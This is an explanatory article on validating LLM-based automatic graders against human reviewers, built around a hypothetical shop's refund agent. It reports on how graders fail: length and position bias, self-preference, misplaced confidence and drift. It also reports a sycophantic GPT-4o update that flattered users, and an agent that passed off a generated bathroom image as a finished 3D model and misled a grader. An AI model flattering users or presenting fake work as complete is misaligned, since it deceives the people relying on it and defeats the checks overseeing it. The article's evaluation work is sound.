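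In all 200 conversations, the supporters were people talking to strangers, not customer service agents with refunds to issue and policies to follow. The study therefore can't show how a grader would treat an agent that puts approved phrases of sympathy into every message.

In two 2026 studies, automatic graders' judgments of tone partly matched people's. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, which covers emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and people's average ratings was 0.65 for empathy and 0.54 for respectful tone. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* found a weaker link. People were more likely to choose the conversation that a model had scored as more empathic, but each extra point of difference raised the odds of agreement by only 15%. Differences in the six component scores didn't predict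 agreement, which casts doubt on checklists that add up such components.

*EmplifAI* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a grader of Japanese medical dialogues. It gave one GPT system an average of 5 out of 5 for general empathy, but crowdworkers rated the same system lower. For most of the other systems, its scores correlated moderately or strongly with people's. A shop that serves customers in several languages would need human labels in each, because politeness conventions differ and good results in English or Japanese may not carry over.

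### When the meaning isn't in the words

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) shows how much a grader's accuracy can depend on information outside the text. The researchers needed a politeness grader for agents playing a social deduction game. On 43 sentences rewritten to follow a particular politeness strategy, the grader matched the human label 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.88. On 135 pieces of feedback about performances such as recitals, it matched 70%, with a kappa of 0.59. It recognised all 31 blunt comments but only one of the 14 indirect criticisms.

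The annotators who labelled the feedback knew what the speaker really thought. "It was interesting" is harsh if the speaker privately gave the recital 0 out of 3, but nothing in the sentence reveals that. A human reader without the private score would probably have missed many of these criticisms too. A grader also needs the earlier messages to judge "As I mentioned earlier", which is a helpful reminder if the agent did mention it and an undeserved reproach if it didn't.

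Automatic graders can judge tone very well when all the evidence is in the conversation. In *ConvoDrift* (2026), a dataset of conversations whose style changes over several turns, Gemini 3 Flash agreed closely with the majority of human annotators on whether the tone had shifted (kappa 0.89) and in which direction (0.93).

A grader may also reward a literal reading even when it has the context. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had five language models explain in one sentence what speakers meant in 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded all the explanations, and trained people rated 60 of them. In one excerpt, an interviewer said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model explained that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this explanation 4.89 out of 5, but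 the grader gave it the equivalent of 2 for faithfulness because the speaker hadn't explicitly said so. The grader gave another explanation full marks for correctness because it summarised an excerpt in the required form, although people gave it 2.44 for treating a change of subject as a substantive point.

The comparison is a little unfair because the grader used a ready-made faithfulness measure that penalises unsupported information, while people rated how well each sentence captured the speaker's meaning. Han and colleagues also chose these examples for their large disagreements, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model. People and the grader gave the same two models the lowest average scores. Still, a shop could easily make the same mistake. If a customer writes "third time lucky, I suppose", a good agent will infer annoyance, but a grader instructed to penalise anything the customer didn't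 say may mark the agent down for it.

### Deference, caution and length

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared human and automatic ratings of five traits in chatbot responses. Each of the 25 models answered 20 everyday prompts several times. A panel of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded all 2,500 responses, and 151 people rated 300 of them, usually with about three ratings per response.

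For single responses, the correlation between human and automatic ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. A deferential response treats the user's framing as authoritative and withholds judgement, while a guarded one is cautious or refuses. The table's first two columns give intraclass correlations, which measure agreement, and the last gives ordinary correlations.

| Trait | People with one another | People with graders, single responses | People with graders, each model's average |
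|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Deference | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

Part of the problem is that people's own ratings were noisy. Their average ratings for deference had a reliability of 0.20, so even a perfect grader could reach a correlation of only about 0.45 with them (the square root of 0.20). Dividing the observed correlation of 0.14 by that ceiling gives roughly 0.31, while the same adjustment for guardedness gives about 0.91. So noise in the human ratings doesn't explain why graders did so much worse on deference. The graders also agreed with each other less on deference, with an average correlation of 0.32 compared with 0.83 for guardedness. Contreras suggests that what counts as deferential depends on conversational norms that differ between graders.

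Averaging over many responses helped with every trait, so a tone grader is more useful for comparing two versions of an agent than for deciding whether one reply was too submissive. The figures may slightly overstate the graders' performance, because Contreras chose the 300 responses to cover the full range of the graders' scores, and a wider range usually raises correlations.

In the same study, the graders' verbosity ratings correlated more strongly with each model's average word count (0.87) than people's ratings did (0.44), but most of this gap could be noise. The human averages for verbosity had a reliability of only 0.31, which limits any correlation with them to about 0.56. Adjusted for this, the human figure is about 0.79. Length is also a fair thing to consider when judging verbosity. It would be more worrying if length affected other scores, but the graders' ratings of responsiveness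 were almost unrelated to length and formatting.

A shop can check for length bias by adding two empty but friendly sentences to 50 replies and seeing whether the grader's sincerity scores rise. If they do, the agent could raise its score just by writing more.

### Recognising warmth and valuing it

Two graders may agree that one reply is warmer and still disagree about which is better. To separate these judgements, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, gave 21 model graders 50,013 pairs of responses and asked which response was better overall and which had more of each of 87 attributes, including warmth, correctness and length. They asked each attribute question twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and used an answer only if it stayed the same.

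Given two home workout plans, 8 graders preferred the first and 11 the second. All 19 agreed that the second plan was more specific, and all 18 with a consistent answer found the first more insightful. They agreed on how the plans differed but weighed those differences differently. Across the dataset, when two graders chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. Seven people showed a similar pattern on 23 selected pairs, agreeing on 92.3% of attribute comparisons but only 62.1% of overall choices.

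The results for tone varied by attribute. The table covers cases in which two graders had chosen different winners:

| Attribute | Agreement on which response has more | Share of comparisons in which both graders gave a consistent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 89.6% | 5.3% |
| Warmth | 89.5% | 16.3% |
| Politeness | 88.9% | 14.2% |
| Adaptation to the audience | 75.0% | 8.5% |
| Respectfulness | 72.4% | 12.3% |

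Agreement was lower for respectfulness and adaptation to the audience, which depend more on who is reading. The high figures for the other attributes need some caution because they leave out most comparisons. Many pairs probably didn't differ in empathy, but graders also changed some answers when the order changed. When Cao and colleagues used a single reading of each pair, agreement on all attributes between graders with different winners fell from 85.9% to 69.5%. The figures also measure agreement only among graders, not with customers.

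Cao and colleagues used each grader's overall choices to estimate how much weight it gave every attribute, and the weights differed a lot between graders. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness. A grader like that could choose a kind reply with the wrong refund date over a curt reply with the right one. The wordier response was the preferred one 79% of the time in one dataset and 27% in another, so favoring long answers may be a fault in one setting and correct in another.

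A company could adapt a grader to its brand voice by keeping the grader's judgements of each attribute and learning how to weight them from its own reviewers' choices. A toy shop and a funeral director may agree about which reply is more playful but want different amounts of playfulness. When Cao and colleagues learned the weights from each dataset's reference labels, average accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. In a smaller test with four graders, 256 labels per dataset raised accuracy by 1.7 to 4.1 points, while 32 labels made two of the graders slightly worse. The labels recorded general quality rather than brand voice, so a company would have to test whether the method works as well for its own style.

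### The update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that looked good on the usual measures, but had to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

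Before OpenAI launched the update, the results of its automatic evaluations, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. But testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI chose to launch because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions on the 27th and began a full rollback on the 28th.

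Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with personality or honesty even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good.

The testers deserve credit, but this one case can't show how far to trust their unease. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. A team that cancelled a release whenever a tester felt uneasy might release very little. It could instead ask the tester which passages caused the unease, look for the same pattern in other transcripts and write a criterion for it. In this case the criterion might have been "The model praises the user without being asked".

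In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote rules of this kind, which forbid unsolicited praise, going along with questionable claims, and presenting the model as having emotions, among other things. They tested 26 models on 969 opening messages, most of them rewritten from real ones, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader. The models broke the flattery rule in 54% of the relevant checks. That is far above the rate in ordinary use, because the researchers selected messages that had already led older models to break a rule. Across all checks, the best recent models, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, broke the rules 13.8% and 19.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for Grok 3.

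Graders from three companies ranked the models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. This supports using them to compare models, but it is little evidence that they agree on a particular reply. Testing only opening messages can also miss problems. In longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 flattered users far more often and fell well down the ranking.

These rules also conflict with some customer service rubrics. "I'm so sorry about your kettle" would help an agent meet Anthropic's example criterion for empathy, but a strict grader could treat it as a claim to have feelings, which Huang and colleagues forbid. A grader can detect the sentence under either rubric, but the shop has to decide whether its agent should write it.

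### Tone criteria for the refund agent

A tone rubric for the shop could combine questions about visible features with a few that need more judgement. Reviewers would answer each question yes or no and quote the words they based their answer on.

| Criterion | Can a grader share it? |
|---|---|
| Any apology names what went wrong | Yes |
| The agent doesn't praise the customer or claim to share the customer's feelings | Yes |
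| The agent doesn't repeat an apology or reassurance from an earlier message | Yes, with the full transcript |
| The agent doesn't become colder or more abrupt during the conversation | Yes, with the full transcript |
| The agent doesn't accept a claim that the shop's records contradict | Perhaps, with the records |
| The agent doesn't play down the problem or hint that the customer caused it | Not yet |
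| After everything that has happened, this customer would probably find the reply sincere | No |

The gushing reply to the kettle buyer fails the first two criteria, so a grader could catch it without judging sincerity. The criterion about the shop's records turns deference, which graders judged poorly, into a narrower factual question. This will probably work better, but the shop should test the criterion before relying on it. Reviewers still judge whether a reply plays down a problem, because the model did poorly at judging whether emotions were dismissed and the other grader failed to recognise indirect criticism.

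As with usefulness, reviewers should answer the overall question, here about sincerity, before they look at the other criteria. If two reviewers label the same 50 or so episodes and agree on sincerity only slightly more often than chance, the shop has no firm standard for testing a grader. It should then look for the words that caused the disagreements, as it did with the deadline rule.

The shop could also ask some customers whether they felt the reply showed an understanding of their problem. Their answers would show whether its reviewers judge tone the way customers do. But the shop shouldn't rely on these answers alone, since the users in OpenAI's trial liked the version that flattered them.

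## When can an automatic grader replace a reviewer, and for how long?

A grader replaces a reviewer when a company acts on the grader's verdict and nobody reads the episode. A grader can agree with people on nearly every episode and still miss most failures, so a high agreement rate is weak evidence that it can replace a reviewer, though it is the evidence companies usually give.

### A grader that is right 90% of the time

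Suppose reviewers have labelled 1,000 of the shop's episodes and rejected 100 of them. A grader catches 30 of the bad episodes and wrongly fails 30 good ones.

| | Reviewers pass | Reviewers fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 870 | 70 | 940 |
| Grader fails | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The grader agrees with reviewers on 900 of 1,000 episodes, but so would a program that passed every episode. The grader fails only 3.3% of the episodes that reviewers passed, but it also passes 70% of the episodes they failed. Its kappa is 0.32, compared with 0 for a program that passes everything.

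The shop could still sensibly use this grader to pick episodes for people to read, because half of the 60 episodes it fails are bad, compared with one in ten overall. At 20 minutes a transcript, a reviewer would find a bad episode every 40 minutes on average by reading those 60, or every 200 minutes by reading at random. But the shop shouldn't close episodes unread because the grader passed them, since 70 of those are bad.

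### A validation procedure

1. Write down what the shop will do with a verdict and how many errors it can accept. It might leave refunds unread if the grader passes them, provided that at most 2% of those are bad. In the example, 7.4% of passed episodes are bad (70 of 940). To meet the limit, the grader would have to catch at least 83 of the 100 failures.
2. Ask reviewers to label episodes without seeing the grader's verdicts, and adjudicate their disagreements.
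3. Divide the labels into a tuning set and a test set before anyone adjusts the grader's prompt. Run the test set once, at the end. If the result leads to another change in the prompt, the shop needs a new test set.
4. Report false passes and false fails separately, with intervals. Missing 70 of 100 failures is compatible with a true false pass rate of 60% to 78%. A grader that misses none of ten failures could still have a false pass rate of 26%.
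5. Compare the grader with a second reviewer who labels the same episodes, and with a trivial rule that ignores the work.
6. Calculate the error rates for each important group. The grader might catch 28 of 40 bad refunds but only 2 of 60 wrong answers about policy. The shop could then consider improving it for refunds, and should stop using it for policy questions.

The separate test set matters because the prompt that scores best during tuning may have done so partly by luck. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 50 bad episodes, and every prompt really has a false pass rate of 30%. If their errors were independent, the best prompt would appear to have a false pass rate of only about 18%.

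Errors in the human labels also distort the results, because error rates calculated from imperfect labels measure agreement with the annotator rather than with the truth (*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, 2026). If reviewers wrongly rejected 2% of the 900 good episodes, a perfect grader would appear to miss 18 of the 118 episodes labelled as failures, or 15%. In a fact-checking test used in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), two graders both seemed to be wrong about 26 answers, but a blind human check found that the evidence didn't support the original label for 24 of them.

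Trivial rules can match human ratings as well as automatic graders do, or better. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared graders with human ratings from seven benchmarks. On one set of chatbot replies, a rule that gave constant ratings matched 60.0% of the human labels, while three language models matched between 39.2% and 54.6%. On another set, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer did about as well as every grader. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) similarly reports that rules that ignored the quality being judged reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

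### Choosing items with Metric Match

A team may need fewer labels to measure how closely a grader's scores follow people's if it chooses the items carefully. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other language models to find a representative set. If the shop's grader has scored 1,000 replies for warmth from 1 to 5, and reviewers have time to score 30, this method would choose which 30 they score.

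1. Several other models score all 1,000 replies.
2. A program calculates the correlation between the grader's scores and each other model's, and takes the average. Say it is 0.70.
3. The program draws 20 random sets of 30 replies and repeats the calculation within each set.
4. It keeps the set whose average is closest to 0.70, and people score those 30 replies.
5. The correlation between the grader and people in that set is the estimate for all 1,000.

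The method assumes that a set typical of how the grader agrees with other models is probably also typical of how the grader agrees with people. Unell and colleagues tested this in 75 combinations of a grader and a rated quality, using 5 to 50 human labels. The average error was 18.7% lower than with random selection, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same error. In their example, medical experts cost $500 an hour and take five minutes per label, so using 25 labels instead of 50 saves $1,041.67.

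These gains are averages, but a team will use the method only once. When the researchers averaged the errors over 40 trials, Metric Match beat random selection in 83.8% of comparisons, but it won only 53.8% of single trials. With 50 labels, it won about half of single trials (46.5% to 52.8%, depending on the measure of agreement).

Metric Match also doesn't test what the shop needs to know before it leaves episodes unread. Two of its four measures are rank correlations, which would be perfect even if the grader scored every reply a point too high. Fifty labels from the 1,000 episodes above would include only about five failures, far too few to estimate a false pass rate. The method could help a team drop weak graders early, but the final test still needs a set with plenty of failures.

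### The Remote Labor Index grader

Even a carefully calibrated grader can make serious errors when the agents it grades change. The Remote Labor Index, run by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, is a collection of real freelance projects, such as 3D models, floor plans and animated advertisements. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

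The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to automate these evaluations. The grader was a frontier agent that opened both pieces of work in real applications, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether the client would accept the agent's version. The researchers calibrated it on four earlier agents (Manus 1.6 Max, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) by adjusting a single threshold until its overall acceptance rate roughly matched the human rate of 3.3%. Then they applied it to two newer models.

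| Agent | Human evaluators | Automatic grader | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9× |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3× |

The grader's figure for Opus 4.8 was even higher than the 15.8% that people gave Fable 5, the best model they had tested.

These totals imply that the grader accepted at least 12% of the GPT-5.5 projects that people rejected (11.65 of 93.75 percentage points), even if it accepted every project that they accepted. So at least 65% of its approvals of GPT-5.5's work were wrong. On the earlier agents, its false pass rate can't have been much above 3%, because it accepted only about 3% of all projects. But matching the total was a weak test of the grader, since a program that accepted 3.3% of projects at random would also have passed.

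The Center for AI Safety argues that grading this work properly takes the same skills as doing it. A grader has to open the files in professional software, use it competently and judge the result as a client would, and today's agents are still weak at using such software. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it delivered, but its 3D model was untextured and malformed. A grader could discover this only by opening and inspecting the model. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers don't report a direct test of it. Newer agents' failures may also simply look more like successes, which would mislead a grader of any given skill.

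The grader still ranked the AI models well. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.90 with the human results, and it put both new models clearly above the older ones. The Center for AI Safety therefore considers it useful for tracking relative progress but no substitute for people in measuring absolute capability. A shop could use such a grader to choose which of five agent versions to send for human review, but not to promise a client that 18% of projects will be acceptable. Even the ranking needs occasional human checks, because an agent that gets better at faking pictures could outrank one that builds better models.

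### Where graders come close to people

Graders do much better when they are given the answers. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents on 130 requests with missing details, such as booking "my usual restaurant" for tomorrow. The agent has to infer some details from the user's past activity and ask a simulated user for others. Claude Sonnet 5 graded each criterion as pass or fail, and two people checked its verdicts on 100 episodes. It agreed with them on 95.7% of criteria (kappa 0.89) and on 97.0% of verdicts on overall task success (kappa 0.94).

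The agents succeeded on 26% to 48% of tasks, so a rule that failed everything would probably have agreed with people only about two-thirds of the time, which is too low to explain this result. But the grader's job was unusually well defined. It had the user's hidden profile, the intended answers and a checklist for each task, so it only had to check whether the agent had booked the right restaurant for the right number of people. The validation also used only one human annotator per episode, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed, and the agreement figures don't separate false passes from false fails.

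A grader can also match people on one question about an episode and do badly on the next. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) broke 305 long computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals and had people answer four questions about each of the agents' steps, which took more than 5,000 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol then answered the same questions for about $250 in fees. The table gives macro-F1, a score that counts the rarer answer as heavily as the common one, so a grader can't do well by always answering yes. The human scores come from a second person who labelled the same steps independently.

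| Question about the step | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 | 0.99 |
| Has the agent completed the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 | 0.94 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 | 0.87 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 | 0.85 |

People agreed closely on progress and feasibility, so the subjectivity of these questions, which Wang and colleagues suspect is the reason the grader did worse on them, can't fully explain the result. More reasoning made the feasibility verdicts slightly worse. People judged 15.3% of cases infeasible, while the grader did so in 9.7% of cases without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort. But reasoning also raised the grader's score on completion from 67.8 to 94.3, so a team that tuned the effort setting on completion alone would not notice the decline on feasibility.

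This suggests that the shop could use a grader to confirm that the agent ordered a replacement kettle. It would be much riskier to use the grader to judge whether the agent was right to give up on delivering one by Friday.

### Stable graders can be biased

Running a grader again shows whether its verdicts are stable, but a biased grader can be very stable. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders that chose the better of two answers. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but it chose the answer in its favoured position about 69% of the time instead of 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and chose its favoured position about 63% of the time. Averaging more runs wouldn't fix this bias, because averaging shrinks only the random part of a grader's error (*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence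 Selection*, 2026).

Norman and colleagues recommend a minimum check before a team deploys a grader. The team should correct agreement for chance, swap the order of the answers, run the grader at least three times, and test it on at least two different benchmarks. The advice to use more than one benchmark is well supported, since Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 graders on one and 20th on another. But public benchmarks can't replace labels from a shop's own episodes.

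They warn that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Their explanation is chance agreement of about one-third, but that would give a kappa of 0.78. A more likely cause is that their agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. A team should calculate both figures on the same episodes.

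#### Preferring their own work

Graders also tend to favour answers from their own model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question, with the models' names hidden. Because a model's own answer might really be the best, they compared the rank it gave that answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

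Hiding the names didn't prevent this bias. Revealing them on 200 of the questions reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places, so the models are probably responding to familiar style or reasoning. Removing the rubric also made little difference, but the format of the verdict mattered. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other models did, yet when scoring from 0 to 5, it gave them 0.75 points less than the others did. The physicians' review is incomplete, so nobody can yet say whose rankings were closer to expert opinion.

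Yes-or-no criteria don't remove self-preference, even if a program can verify the answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that on coding tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failed work as failed work by unrelated models. Because 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, the ratio compares small error rates. But the extra errors are false passes, which are the ones that matter if nobody reads what the grader passes. On HealthBench's health conversations, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

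A shop should therefore use a grader from a different model family than its agent. If it is choosing between agents from two companies, a grader from a third company is safer.

### Combining graders

Model graders tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much adding a second one helps. Suppose the shop adds another grader that also misses 70% of failures, and closes an episode only if both graders pass it. The number of missed failures would fall from 70 to 49 if the graders' errors were independent, but only to 63 if the second grader repeated 90% of the first one's misses.

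The evidence suggests that graders often make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the most confident errors of two decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. Ordinary language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time for one model and 86.5% for the other, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Some of these "errors" may reflect noisy human labels or a different reading of the scale. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly estimates that a panel of nine graders is worth about two independent votes, and that adding graders beyond five brings almost no benefit. A mixed panel can still help with self-preference: Pombal and colleagues found that using graders from five model families reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

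It is more promising to combine different types of check, as in the clause-by-clause checks for the returns policy, because a persuasive apology won't affect the result of a program that looks up a refund in the database. A model grader's approval should never override a failed code-based check on a critical criterion, although a person may find that the check itself is wrong.

Grading code can misread a model's answer. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) examined the programs that score multiple-choice tests about images. Asked whether an industrial part was defective, one model replied, "The object is a nail." The official program picked the option with the most similar spelling, which was "Yes", and marked the answer correct. Changing only the rule for unclear answers moved accuracy by up to 22 percentage points on identical outputs. Marking every unclear answer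 wrong would also cause errors, because in 17% of the non-compliant answers that people checked, the model had given the right answer in words. A code-based check should be able to return "can't tell" and pass the episode on.

### Is the grader's confidence a safe basis for routing?

Reviewers would have less to read if they saw only the episodes where the grader had low confidence. Li and colleagues tested a similar plan with a second model in place of the reviewers. They kept the high-confidence verdicts of JEV, a cheap decision model, and sent the other cases to GPT-6 Astra. Of the 1,610 pairs of answers that they hadn't used to set the confidence threshold, 31% went to GPT-6 Astra. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much.

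JEV's confidence was a reliable sign of accuracy on some tasks but not on others. When its confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 2.1% of ordinary comparisons and 6.5% of harder ones about correctness. But when it had to spot made-up claims in general chatbot responses without a reference text, it matched only 53.5% of the human labels, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its confidence on this task was no better than chance at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones. GPT-5.4 matched 56.0% of the labels, with an average confidence of 0.96. The shop's messages to customers often have no reference text either.

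Asking an ordinary language model how sure it is can be just as misleading. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna answered legal questions, some of which had no correct option. It chose an option for 60% of those questions, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Accepting only answers with confidence above 0.90 removed many of the errors, but finding that threshold required labelled data.

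The risk of losing accuracy also depends on how the threshold is chosen. Li and colleagues found that, with about 100 local labels, choosing the threshold with the best apparent accuracy carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points. Choosing it by the lower end of the confidence interval cut that risk to about 5%. The savings also depend on how good the first grader is. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a weak one had to send the stronger grader 80% of the items in one test to come within a point of it, while a good one had to send only 10%.

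The shop can use its own labels to test whether the grader's confidence helps predict failures. Suppose that 600 of the 940 episodes the grader passed have a confidence of at least 0.9, and that 30 of them are bad. The other 340 include the remaining 40 bad ones. Confidence is informative in this case, because the failure rate is 5% in the first group and 12% in the second. But 5% is well above the shop's limit of 2%, so it still has to review the confident passes.

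Confidence can therefore help decide which extra episodes people read, but it isn't safe as the only rule. The shop could send an episode to a person if any of these is true:

- A code-based check on a critical criterion fails or returns "can't tell".
- A mistake would be costly, for instance because the refund is over $100.
- The verdict depends on a policy clause without a ruling, or on a criterion for which the grader failed validation.
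- A code-based check and a model grader contradict each other.
- The grader's confidence is below a threshold that the shop has tested on its own labels.
- A random draw selects the episode, however confident the grader is.

The shop needs the random draw because no other rule can reveal failures that every grader confidently passes. The studies of JEV sent uncertain cases to a stronger model rather than to people, so the shop should measure the accuracy of its own arrangement as a whole.

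### When to validate again

A validation result applies to one combination of agent, grader, rubric, policy and customers. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for when an unchanged grader agrees less with people because users, policies or cases have changed. Statistical guarantees don't prevent such drift. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), for example, presents a grader that declines to judge uncertain cases and keeps its error rate below a chosen limit with high probability, but only if the labelled examples come from the same population as the new cases.

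What the shop has to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New agent model or a major new prompt | Label new episodes, especially ones the grader passes |
| New grader model or prompt | Run the new grader on the existing test set, if nobody has tuned it on that set |
| New or reworded criterion | Relabel the test set for that criterion, then run the grader again |
| New policy or casebook ruling | Correct the labels it affects, add new cases, then run the grader again |
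| New country, language, product or type of customer | Label a sample from the new group and report its error rates separately |

A new agent requires more new review than any other change, because old labels can't show how well the grader handles new kinds of failure. To confirm that at most 2% of the refunds the grader passes are bad, reviewers would have to read about 150 of them and find no failures, which would take 50 hours. Until they finish, the grader can flag episodes but shouldn't close them.

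The grader can also change without warning if its provider updates the model. To detect this, *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the current grader regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled episodes. Because the episodes and labels never change, only a change in the grader can alter the results. If the grader's agreement with human labels holds steady on the fixed set but falls on new episodes, the shop should look for a change in the agent, the customers or the reviewers' standards.

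Frequent checks produce false alarms. If the shop tests for a change every week at the usual 5% level, and the weekly results are independent, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. In simulations in *Who Drifted*, a common procedure that repeats the test after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of cases where nothing had changed. A team that wants to check continuously needs a test designed for repeated use. A simpler option is a much stricter level, such as 0.1% for each weekly test.

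*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a working version of this routine. Each week, people label about 300 explanations, drawn from those the grader approved, sent back for revision or rejected, with extra weight on new items in the catalogue. If the grader drifts, the team retunes it, a person approves the new rubric before it goes live, and the team keeps the old one in case the new one does worse. The grader stayed within the range of human agreement throughout a large online trial, so the team never had to retune it, though they needed the weekly labels to know this.
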